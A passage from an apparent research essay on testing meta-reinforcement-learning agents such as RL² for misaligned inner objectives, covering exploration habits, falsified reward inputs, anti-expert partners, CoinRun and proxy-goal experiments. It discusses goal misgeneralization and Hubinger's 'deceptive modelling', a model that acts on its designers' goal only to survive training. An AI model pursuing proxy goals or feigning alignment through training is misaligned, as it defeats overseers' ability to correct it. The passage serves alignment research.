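| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The agent used what it had found in the first episode, but not perfectly. Its second path was no longer than its first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones. In the third episode, which went beyond its training, it lost about a quarter of the improvement in small mazes and over half in large ones.

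Duan and colleagues report that the agent usually went straight to the target in the second episode but sometimes continued to explore. They think it forgot where the target was, and they expect better outer-loop algorithms to help. The published figures don't show that forgetting was the cause. The second path could also be longer than the first without renewed exploration, because the agent may have found the target by luck the first time, and it picks its actions partly at random.

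The agent probably did not learn from its two-episode lifetimes to alternate between exploring and returning to the target. If it had, its paths in small mazes would have averaged about 52 steps in the third and fifth episodes and 39 in the fourth, and they did not. In large mazes the averages do rise, fall and rise again, but by only about 7 steps, and each has a margin of error of about 6.

Another navigation experiment suggests that recurrent agents can remember a goal well. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a maze with a fixed layout and a goal hidden in one of four alcoves. The agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. But it only had to remember which alcove held the goal, while the agent from Duan's group also had to remember a new layout.

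An experimenter in 2018 could have separated forgetting from habit in three ways:

- **Delay:** Hold the agent in a closed room for 0, 50 or 200 steps before the second episode. Renewed exploration should become more common with longer delays if the agent forgets, but a habit shouldn't depend on the delay.
- **Reminder:** Start the second episode with the target in view. A forgetful agent should go to it, while an agent with a strong habit of exploring might walk past.
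- **Probe:** Train a linear probe to predict the target's position from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds even in episodes where the agent goes exploring, the network has kept the information but may not be using it.

The reminder is the most direct of these tests, because it doesn't require the experimenter to interpret the network's memory.

Recent results with other architectures fit the forgetting explanation better. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested agents in mazes that gave a reward only at the goal. They measured how much the places visited in one episode overlapped with those visited in the next, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Their own agent, which has a more capable memory, scored 0.792 and covered 44.7% of the maze. One transformer agent scored 0.935 and covered 25.0%, and another scored 1.000 and covered 33.0%. When Najar and colleagues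 switched off their agent's memory updates within episodes, its success in new mazes dropped sharply.

Repeating the same search can therefore be a sign of poor memory. However, the three agents differed in more than memory, and the overlap scores come from early in training. High overlap is also ambiguous, because an agent that has found the goal and takes the same short route every time would score close to 1.

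### Searching where the goals used to be

Agents can also learn where to explore. Suppose an agent starts in the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. Reaching an invisible goal gives a reward of 1, and the goal stays in place for a lifetime of five episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. In 99% of training lifetimes the goal is in the four western columns, and in the other 1% it is in the four eastern ones. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and puts every goal in the east.

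The Bayesian benchmark would search the whole west before crossing to the east. Each of the 36 western cells holds the goal with probability 0.99/36, or 2.75%, while the 36 eastern cells together have a probability of only 1%, so even one unvisited western cell is more likely to hold the goal than the entire east. The benchmark therefore reaches the east on its 38th step at the earliest, and an agent that spends 40 steps searching the wrong half of the grid may be behaving ideally.

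Later episodes are more informative if the agent has already found the goal. To guarantee this, the experimenter could start some agents next to the eastern goal in the first episode and return them to the centre for the second.

| Explanation | First episode, starting from the centre | Later episodes, after the agent has reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward and expects the goal in the west | searches the west once, then crosses over | goes straight to the goal |
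| Forgets where it has been | searches the same western cells again | searches again, even when the goal is in the west |
| Cannot find its way in the east | crosses over, then wanders or gets stuck | fails to return to the goal |
| Searches the west out of habit | searches the west, perhaps repeatedly | makes a detour through the west before going to the goal |
| Pursues being in the west | stays in the west | goes west and stays there |

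The experimenter would repeat the test with western goals at the same distance from the centre. If an agent returns directly to western goals but not to eastern ones, the reason can't be a generally poor memory. The agent may still be worse at remembering eastern positions, because it rarely had to in training. Extra training lifetimes on a green background, with goals anywhere in the grid, would teach it to remember them.

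Here too, walls that the experimenter rearranges between lifetimes would help to distinguish a goal from a fixed sequence of moves.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that learned exploration concentrates on the places where training goals lie. The method trains one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first has found. The exploring policy receives a bonus for experiences that help to identify the task, plus a share of the ordinary reward. The bonus is the difference between the prediction errors of two models, one given only the agent's experience so far and the other also given the task's identity.

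In one test, a simulated robot moved on a plane, and the goals lay on a semicircle. Early in training, the bonus was high wherever the robot had not yet been. Later, it was high only where a goal might be, and it averaged almost zero in an area that produced random noise. This bonus would encourage an agent to search the semicircle and ignore other places. RL² has no such bonus, so the result makes it plausible that RL² agents learn to search a particular region, but does not show that they do.

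### When agents learn not to explore

RL² can also explore too little. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on Krazy World, a family of grids with goals, deadly squares, locks and keys. The colours and controls can change from task to task, so a good agent first has to find out what everything does. Plain RL² performed poorly, and the researchers found that it typically located one goal and then stopped exploring.

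Their remedy, E-RL², sets aside the first few episodes of a lifetime for exploration. The network still receives its rewards as inputs during these episodes, but the outer loop counts them as zero. The return that it credits to step i is

$$R_i = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{j}\, r_j\, \chi_j$$

where χ is 0 in exploration episodes and 1 in all others. An action in an exploration episode can therefore earn credit only through what happens in later ones. With three exploration episodes, E-RL² achieved the best final results on Krazy World. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes another method from 2018, MAESN, which also did much better than RL² in its creators' tests. So an experimenter in 2018 had alternatives if plain RL² would not learn to explore.

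E-RL² would complicate a test for misaligned objectives. Its agents might ignore easy rewards in the first three episodes even when there is nothing to discover. That would look like a wrong goal to an observer who counts all rewards, but the outer loop's objective excludes them. Stadie and colleagues distinguish agents forced to explore by "mathematical trickery" from agents that truly want to explore, and hope future work will produce the second kind.

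*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) explains how ordinary training can teach an agent to avoid exploration. An untrained agent can't yet make good use of what it discovers, so if exploring reduces immediate reward, it also reduces total reward, and the outer loop discourages it. The agent then never collects the information it would need to learn to exploit, so longer training doesn't help.

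Norman and Clune demonstrated this on a bandit with one arm that always gave a reward of 0.5 and others that gave 0 on average, though some were much better. Four of five RL² agents learned to pull only the 0.5 arm, for a total reward of 50 over 100 pulls. The five agents averaged 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 127.7 for Norman and Clune's method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting. When the fixed reward was 0 instead of 0.5, RL² did well. In a simulated maze where most of the reward locations carried a penalty, RL² agents learned to spin on the spot.

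The agent of Wang and colleagues probably learned to give up immediate reward for information because the information in their bandit was very easy to use. Suppose a half-trained agent checks the information arm, then pulls the target on a share h of its four remaining pulls and a random candidate on the rest. It earns 0.55 + 4 × (5h + 1.4(1 − h)) on average, while pulling random candidates on all five pulls earns 7. Checking therefore earns more once h reaches 6%. Wang's group also rewarded the network for varied actions early in training, which would have kept it trying the information arm.

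Agents that don't explore are poor evidence of a wrong goal. The training process explains why an agent spins in place, though it might appear to value staying where it is, and the agent falls short of the benchmark even on the training tasks. An experimenter studying exploration habits should first confirm that the agents explore well in training, and should choose tasks where they can learn to, such as the eleven-armed bandit.

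### Whether exploration is always a means to later reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested when exploration emerges in agents that receive no bonus for exploring. They trained a language model to choose actions in three-armed bandits and in Frozen Lake grids. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average. The scores in this table run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play.

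| Average episodes per task | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Reducing the agent's memory to 32 tokens of history had a similar effect, lowering its bandit score to −0.052. These results fit the view that agents learn to explore because it leads to more reward later, although the scores measure reward and exploration only indirectly.

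Another result fits that view less well. Rentschler and Roberts also trained agents to maximize reward in the current episode alone. In the bandits, these agents did about as well as the original agents. They chose almost at random at first and less randomly as they gained experience, a pattern Rentschler and Roberts compare to Thompson sampling. In Frozen Lake they scored 0.408 instead of 0.670, still far above random play. So an agent may explore because it is uncertain which action is best, without any training that linked exploration to later reward.

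The eleven-armed bandit would also help to identify a learned exploration strategy. An agent that explores only because it is uncertain might try the candidate arms in a random order, but it has no reason to single out an arm that it expects to give less reward than the others. Singling out the information arm is therefore better evidence of a learned strategy than random variation is.

The experimenter should also test the repaired design on agents that are known to seek information. A bonus like that of Zhang and colleagues, given for every check that narrows down the target's position, would produce such agents. They should keep checking when the target's reward is 1.1 and stop when the target is marked. If they don't, the test can't detect the behaviour it was designed to detect, and a negative result from ordinary RL² agents would mean very little.

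## Changing the reward signal the agent sees

An experimenter can also keep the training task unchanged and falsify the agent's reward input. The network then receives a number that differs from the reward the agent earns, and the agent may have to give up one to pursue the other.

### The 2019 proposal

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes a "reward side-channels" experiment that changes the reward an agent observes at test time. The experimenter measures how much the agent keeps optimizing the original reward and how much it switches to the new signal.

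Hubinger asks for two comparisons, one with an agent that receives no reward input and one with an agent that receives the reward each available action would earn on the next step. On a bandit with fixed payouts, the second agent only has to pick the action with the highest number, so we would expect it to follow altered numbers most readily.

He also suggests adding noise to the observed reward, or passing the reward through a function, such as a neural network with random weights, before the agent observes it. The agent might then see a reward of 1 as 0.2 and a reward of 0 as 0.7. If it learned this mapping in training, it would earn plenty of reward while observing low numbers, and the experimenter could rule out that it was simply attracted to high inputs.

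Hubinger wants to find out whether models tend to hold their goals internally or to refer to something in their environment. In a comment under the post, he describes three possibilities:

- **Internalization:** training writes the goal directly into the model's parameters.
- **Corrigible modelling:** the model forms a concept of what its designers want as part of its picture of the world, and training makes the model's objective point to that concept.
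- **Deceptive modelling:** the model forms the same concept but acts on it only as a means of surviving training.

A model that has purely internalized its goal should either keep optimizing the old reward or fail at both the old reward and the new signal. A model that relies purely on modelling should fail at the old reward and succeed at the new signal. Hubinger considers the second outcome the interesting one, although it would not distinguish corrigible from deceptive modelling.

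He asked people who tried any of his experiments to send him their results. The latest post listed as linking to the proposal is from January 2023, and none of the listed posts has a title indicating that someone ran this experiment.

### Why inverting a bandit's reward settles little

Wang and colleagues tested one of Hubinger's comparison conditions three years before he proposed it. They removed the reward input and kept the others, and performance fell to chance on the two-step task and on every bandit, even the easiest. They don't say whether they retrained the agents without the input, but it makes no difference. The program chooses at random which lever or state gives the most reward, and none of the remaining inputs depend on that choice, so no policy could beat chance, whatever objective it pursued.

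Inverting the reward input has an equally predictable effect. Suppose an experimenter trains an agent on two levers that give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, freezes the weights, and then sends the network a 0 for every reward and a 1 for every failure. An ideal agent would soon settle on the 0.1 lever, because it now appears to be the better one. Over 100 pulls, the agent would earn about 11 rewards instead of about 89 (calculated).

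This is modelling by Hubinger's criteria, since the agent fails at the old reward and succeeds at the new signal. But the ideal agent maximizes true reward by definition. It pulls the wrong lever because its evidence is false, much as a driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on full may run out of petrol without wanting to. The inversion shows that the agent relies on its reward input, which we already knew from removing that input. If an agent kept earning 89 rewards, the most likely explanation would be that a mistake in the experiment gave it information about the levers in another way.

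The proposal makes more sense for tasks in which the agent could have internalized a goal. Suppose an agent collects fruit on a grid, and apples carry the reward in every training lifetime. The network doesn't need its reward input, so it may keep collecting apples after the experimenter makes that input higher for pears. If the rewarded fruit instead varies from lifetime to lifetime, the network has to use the input and should switch to pears. The result depends heavily on how much the reward function varied in training. An RL² agent needs some variation, because otherwise it has nothing to learn within a lifetime.

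### Adding a second sign of reward

The experimenter can add a second signal of reward by showing a coin on the screen whenever the agent earns a reward. The network observes both the coin and its usual reward input, and the outer loop uses the true reward throughout.

If the experimenter inverts only the reward input, an agent can still find the better lever by watching the coins. If it follows the inverted number instead, it may be aiming for a high number, or it may treat the number as better evidence than the coins. The experimenter can separate these explanations by giving the agent an action that raises the number without earning anything, provided the agent has learned what the coins mean.

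1. In most training lifetimes, the coin and the reward input agree.
2. In a third of them, the reward input is stuck, at 0 in some lifetimes and at 1 in others, so that only the coins are informative.
3. In 1% of them, there is also a striped lever. Pulling it sends the network a 1 but produces no coin and no reward.
4. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs only lifetimes with the striped lever.

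The stuck inputs teach the agent to rely on the coins. Training needs to include inputs stuck at 0 and inputs stuck at 1. If the input were only stuck at 0, an agent could do well by treating either a coin or a 1 as a sign of reward, and it would then pull the striped lever because it takes the 1 to mean reward.

The Bayesian benchmark never pulls the striped lever, because it is computed from the training distribution, in which the lever is worthless. An agent that always pulls it loses about 89 rewards in the lifetimes where it appears, but only 0.9 per training lifetime on average, so the outer loop only weakly discourages the habit. If an agent uses coins well when its reward input is stuck, but pulls the striped lever a hundred times without seeing a coin, it may well be pursuing the number. It might instead have learned that coins matter only when the input is stuck. Another possibility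 is that it pulls the lever for its stripes, which could be tested by making the lever send a 0 in some test lifetimes. An agent that pulls the lever for its number should then stop, while one that pulls it for its stripes should continue.

### A colour that usually marks the better lever

The experimenter can also set a proxy against the reward signal without altering the signal. Suppose both levers are grey in half of the training lifetimes, and one is red in the other half. The levers yield 0.9 and 0.1, and the red lever is the better one in a fixed share of the lifetimes that have a red lever. At test, the experimenter always makes the red lever the worse one.

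This resembles the earlier test with red and blue levers, but the grey lifetimes force the agent to learn from outcomes in half of its training. Without them, and with red always better, the outer loop would have no reason to produce an inner learner. If red is right 99% of the time, then after s rewards and f failures on the red lever, the ideal agent's log-odds that red is better are

$$L = \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + (s-f)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 4.6 + 2.2\,(s-f)$$

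Two failures in a row bring this down to 0.2, so the agent still chooses red. A third makes it negative, and the agent switches. When red is the worse lever, the first three pulls all fail 73% of the time, and the agent switches after 3.75 pulls on average.

The experiment measures how long a trained agent keeps pulling red beyond this point. An agent that pursued only reward would need to have started with odds of more than 3 billion to 1 on red to still pull it after ten straight failures. An agent that always pulls red earns 0.8 fewer rewards per coloured lifetime on average, out of about 90, so a preference for red could remain after training.

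Hubinger suggested adding noise, which allows a further test. If the experimenter flips one in five observed rewards at random, during both training and testing, each failure shifts the log-odds by only 1.05, and the benchmark switches after five straight failures instead of three. An agent that weighs colour against outcomes should also tolerate about two more failures before switching. There is no particular reason to expect the same change in an agent that pursues red for its own sake.

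The main rival explanation for the extra persistence is undertraining. In 20,000 lifetimes, the length of training in Wang's first bandit experiment, the agent would see 10,000 coloured lifetimes, and red would be worse in only about 100 of them. It might learn to pull red when there is a red lever and to go by outcomes when there isn't, without learning to combine the two. Training for 2 million lifetimes would provide about 10,000 exceptions and take 200 million steps, as many as Wang's group used for their whole search through training settings. If the extra persistence disappears with longer training, undertraining is a good explanation for it. But longer training also gives the outer loop more opportunity to remove a preference for red, so the disappearance would not prove that the preference had never existed.

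A better control keeps the exposure equally rare by adding about 100 training lifetimes in which one lever is blue but the colour is unrelated to reward. If the agent learns promptly from outcomes on these levers, it does not need frequent exposure to a colour to learn from rewards. This control is still slightly easier than the main test, because the agent does not have to overcome a habit of pulling the blue lever.

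The experimenter can also delay the colour. In some lifetimes both levers start out grey, and one turns red after 50 pulls, again with 99% reliability. By then an ideal agent has seen about 40 more outcomes in favour of the better lever than against it, which gives log-odds of about 88. If the worse lever turns red, that subtracts only 4.6, so the ideal agent stays with the better lever. An agent that pursues red would leave a lever that has given a reward 90% of the time. A real network may not count so exactly, and the colour could briefly mislead it, but a few failures should then send it back. If it stays on red for the remaining 50 pulls, a mistaken belief about which lever is better is a poor explanation.

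### An agent that followed a misleading partner

DeepMind researchers obtained a result close to this design, with a partner in place of the colour. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn from another player's example. The agent is an LSTM with 512 units that observes its own reward, an arrangement they modelled on the work of Duan's and Wang's groups.

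The agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, which the program picks at random for each lifetime. Either direction around the cycle is correct. The first sphere always earns a reward of 1, and so does each correct one after it. A wrong sphere earns a reward of -1, and the agent then starts a new sequence from there.

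For part of each training lifetime, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order. The agent earns nothing for following the bot, but an additional training objective makes the network predict where the bot is. The bot appears and disappears at random, so the agent does best if it remembers the order and carries on alone. In 1,000 trials after training, every complete lap the agent made went around the cycle in the direction the bot had shown it.

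Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 random seeds in landscapes with five spheres and kept the bot present throughout. The agent followed the anti-expert and collected penalty after penalty, even though it received each one as an observation. It scored far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

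Bhoopchand's group had noticed the problem in their own tests. When a bot showed the right route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, the agent kept following it. When a bot showed a wrong route from the start and then disappeared, the agent repeated the wrong route by itself. A goal of repeating the demonstrated route fits this last result better than a goal of staying close to the bot, which can't explain what the agent did after the bot was gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent memorizes a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, and suggest moving the spheres at the moment the bot leaves.

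The penalties contained enough information to solve the task. Five spheres have 12 possible cyclic orders, if the two directions count as one. Each penalty for going from one sphere to another shows that the two are not neighbours in the correct cycle. If the anti-expert leads the agent through four different spheres, the possibilities shrink as follows (calculated):

| Penalties so far | Orders still possible |
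|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

After three penalties, an agent that relied more on its rewards than on its partner could have worked out the correct order and earned a reward at every later sphere. Even choosing one of the other four spheres at random would have helped, because right after a mistake two of them are correct and two are wrong, so the expected reward is 0 instead of −1.

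Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, and it meets their criteria because the agent navigates competently and its behaviour serves an identifiable goal. The result is weaker evidence about what the agent values, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. Given that experience, the Bayesian benchmark would assign a probability close to one to the partner being right. The agent had never trained with a partner that led it into penalties, so its training offered little guidance on whether to trust the partner or the rewards.

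The agent may also have lacked the skill of finding the order by itself. When the bot was absent from the start, it could not solve the task. The training curriculum helps to explain why. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent relied on the expert with

$$CT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(F + H) - S}{E}$$

E is the expert's score. F, H and S are the agent's scores with the expert present for the whole lifetime, for the first half of it, and not at all, respectively. The training score is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that follows but forgets, and about 1 for one that follows and remembers. The program made the tasks harder when the training score rose above a threshold and easier when it fell too low. This kept the score roughly between 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent never reached the stage of doing without the expert.

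Agents trained on small, fixed tasks with four spheres did reach that stage. According to the same team's *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), these agents first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experimenting, after which they scored higher than the expert. They would be much better subjects for the anti-expert test because they can use their own rewards to find the order. With four spheres, a single penalty is enough to identify the order, since each sphere has only one other that is not its neighbour. If such an agent kept following an anti-expert, it would probably not be because it lacked the skill to find the order itself.

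To address the belief explanation as well, the experimenter could replace the expert with an anti-expert in 1% of training lifetimes. An agent that pursues reward should then stop trusting its partner after one or two penalties, since a single penalty could come from an accidental collision with a wrong sphere. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a broader mix, including noisy experts and experts with other objectives, so that agents learn whom to imitate. This is a sensible remedy, but a mix varied enough to stop agents from following bad partners would also remove the behavior the experiment is meant to measure.

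The team also found a unit in the network that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. We would expect this in an agent that tracks its progress along a route. The finding doesn't show that the network ignores reward, because other units may carry that information. The unit's activity alone also doesn't show whether it influences the agent's behaviour. Probing the network for the last few rewards and editing its activations would be more informative.

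### Agents that switched when their goal input changed

Agents do not always persist in what they were doing. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents in XLand, a large family of simulated 3D games. Each agent receives a description of its own goal, which may combine several conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. It earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied. The agents do not observe their reward, but they can compare the goal description with what they see.

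During training, an agent's goal stayed the same throughout each lifetime. Stooke and colleagues then changed the goal partway through the lifetime on 500 tasks, and the agents scored almost as well as they did with a fixed goal.

The results probably differ from those of the partner experiment because of what varied during training. XLand agents met a huge range of goal descriptions, so they could earn reward only by acting on whatever description they received. An agent that had internalized one goal would have done badly on nearly every other game. The agents with the expert bot never had to choose between their partner and their reward. In Hubinger's terms, the XLand agents refer to a goal in their environment.

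However, the XLand test can't reveal a misaligned objective. When the experimenters changed the description, the reward changed with it, so the same behaviour satisfied both. To separate the description from the reward, an experimenter would have to train agents whose goal descriptions are wrong in 1% of lifetimes, and let the agents observe their rewards. The description would then have the same role as the red lever.

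More recent agents do not always switch so smoothly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests in which language models had to minimize emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit for another ten. The models had to notice on their own when they had passed the threshold for switching. Most drifted from the current goal in both phases. Unlike the older GPT-4o-mini, the newer models consistently identified the new goal at the switch, but they often seemed unable to pursue it effectively. An observer who saw only their actions might conclude that they still had the old goal. In a separate test that reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models followed the new one much better than Qwen and Claude models did.

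### What happens when the reward stops

An experimenter can also remove the reward instead of falsifying it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this case as a model of how children keep the values of absent parents. Their agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with a green square and three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves, and the agent receives only the penalty for steps.

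An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present and supplied those predictions as rewards afterwards. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning from the predicted rewards alone. After training on grids with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five and ended up performing significantly better than an agent with frozen weights.

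The internal rewards could also teach the agent the wrong behavior. When the second network had learned from only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose while its visits to the square fell, because the agent had learned to move in loops that the faulty network rewarded.

This is a clear case of an agent pursuing a learned proxy, but it differs from a misaligned inner learner because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the proxy as a separate component, and the training algorithm kept changing the agent's weights to maximize it. The ordinary agent's collapse also depended on continued training. With frozen weights, that agent would have kept walking to the green square, because its policy had no reward input and nothing else had changed.

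A frozen RL² agent falls in between, since it can still use its activations to unlearn what it learned earlier in its lifetime. Suppose the experimenter lets an agent make 50 pulls on two levers that give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then fixes its reward input at 0. Each further pull looks like a failure. By then, an ideal agent has seen about 40 more outcomes that favour the better lever than outcomes that favour the other, so it needs about 40 apparent failures to cancel that lead. It then alternates between the two levers (calculated).

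The agent persists for those 40 pulls without any visible reward because its earlier evidence still favors the lever, though it might seem to have internalized the lever's value. An experimenter should therefore compare how long the agent persists after 10, 20 and 50 pulls of experience. If it persists longer after more experience, as the ideal agent does, there is no need to suppose that it values the lever for its own sake. If it persists equally long in every case, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network with a limited memory for evidence could also behave this way.

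### Rewards that carry over to later lifetimes

Another of Hubinger's proposals tests when agents look beyond the current episode, because some safety methods depend on agents that don't. The experimenter adds a side-channel through which the agent can raise its reward in the next episode, and measures whether the agent uses it. Hubinger also suggests trying population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces the less successful ones with altered copies of the others.

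RL² trains an agent to maximize total reward over a lifetime of several episodes, so we should expect the agent to give up reward in one episode if that earns it more in the next. It would be more surprising if the agent gave up reward to benefit the next lifetime.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested incentives of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest environment, an action that earns less reward immediately makes the next episode more rewarding. Population-based training could produce agents that took this action even when each agent's learning algorithm counted only reward from the current episode. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes produced such agents too.

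Whether this is a misaligned inner objective is debatable. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal imagined a training scheme that randomizes an agent's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Over a very long run, the remaining agents will tend to be ones that also secure success in future episodes. The commenter argued that such agents do what the scheme as a whole selects for, even though the reward in each episode covers only that episode. Hubinger accepted that one could see this as a problem with the outer objective, but considered it an important safety concern either way.

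If an RL² agent gives up reward in one lifetime to gain more in later ones, an experimenter should first check what the whole training procedure selects for, including any step that compares agents and keeps the best. Wang's bandit tasks avoid this problem because the program draws new payouts for every lifetime and the agent cannot affect them.

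## How the results would compare with later demonstrations

Nobody appears to have run the RL² tests described so far, but researchers have since demonstrated related failures in other systems. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstration in 2021, using ordinary game-playing agents, and later researchers extended the work to language models.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The networks had no memory and did not receive their reward as an input.

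In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, or just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where agents reached the wall, they kept going, which suggests a goal of moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the system had learned different proxies. The outer loop that Wang's group used also trained a critic, so an experimenter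 in 2018 should not have assumed that its estimates revealed what the agent was pursuing.

They also ran three experiments in mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner:** The reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner in training. When the experimenters moved the cheese, agents still went to the corner. Agents went on using the corner as a proxy even when the cheese varied within a region around it in training, until that region was quite large.
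- **Line or gem:** Agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as a wrong goal only if the designers cared about shape and not colour, which the training reward did not specify.
- **Keys and chests:** Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

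CoinRun shows competent behaviour in the wrong direction, but it doesn't separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief. "The coin gives a reward" and "the end of the level gives a reward" fitted the training levels equally well, so even an ideal agent would have had no evidence that the coin mattered. Without memory, the agent also could not learn from reaching the end and getting no reward. An RL² version could keep the coin in the same place for several episodes and let the agent observe its rewards. A wrong belief would be a less convincing explanation if the agent kept running to the end after several failures there, and if rare training levels had shown that the coin could be elsewhere.

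The formal definition of goal misgeneralization does not settle the matter either. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by simple rules rather than by trained networks. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the "agent" explanation was about 8 million times as probable as the "device" explanation (calculated from the published averages). For paths that imitated a capability failure, the device explanation was more probable. The method comes from a May 2018 paper by Orseau, McGill and Legg, so an experimenter that year could have applied it to the paths of RL² agents on a small grid.

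### Agents that kept collecting shields

Shah and colleagues produced a failure by running agents in longer episodes than they had trained on. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of 1, and running into a monster gives a reward of -1 unless the agent has a shield. With a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields give no reward by themselves.

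The researchers trained ten networks on each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps). Each network trained for at least 3 billion steps. For each length, they discarded the best and the worst network and tested the other eight on episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and after that only apples were useful. Agents trained on 25-step episodes still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

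This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the CoinRun result. The 25-step agents shifted towards apples once the monsters were gone, but not far enough. They may have been following a mixture of habits, or they may have expected more monsters to appear, which might be reasonable given their experience. Agents can carry at most ten shields and can observe how many they have, so a useful check would be whether they still head for shields when they have ten. An agent that was only preparing for monsters would have no reason to do so.

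Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a network that included a 256-unit LSTM. Over ten seeds, it learned to go to the end of the level too, and earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Memory alone therefore doesn't prevent the failure. A recurrent network has little chance to learn from reward in CoinRun, though, because reaching the coin ends the episode.

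### How rare the exceptions have to be

The RL² tests designed earlier need exceptions that are common enough to inform an ideal agent but too rare for the outer loop to remove a misdirected preference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off in theory and in experiments.

Suppose that a proxy leads to the best behaviour in all but a share α of training levels, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in most levels and at most 1 in the exceptions, so

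$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{proxy}} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha$$

If training can stop at any policy whose average training return, V, is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at the proxy policy whenever α is no larger than ε. This proves only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends on which policies the training method tends to find.

The experiments used three kinds of maze and networks without memory. The agents could see the whole maze, so after enough exceptions in training, an ideal agent would always pursue the true goal rather than the proxy. The table gives the share of exceptions at which ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, became reliable.

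| Maze | Reward | Proxy | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | reaching the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | opening chests | collecting keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | reaching the dish | about 1% |

When fewer training levels were exceptions, the agents did well in normal levels and pursued the proxy in the exceptional ones. These results are closer to evidence of a misaligned objective than the original CoinRun result, because the training data contained enough information to rule out the proxy. Undertraining could still explain the results, although much longer training in Cheese on a Dish made agents only slightly more robust.

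The results suggest that exceptions in 1% of training lifetimes may be too many for RL² tests. The dish is the nearest equivalent to a red lever, since both are visible objects that usually accompany reward, and a 1% rate of exceptions was enough to remove the failure involving the dish. Making the exceptions rarer has surprisingly little downside in the bandit with levers that yield 0.9 and 0.1. The following figures are calculated for lifetimes with a red lever.

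| Lifetimes in which red is worse | Straight failures before the ideal agent switches | Average reward lost in training by always pulling red |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (tied after 1) | 8 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.008 |

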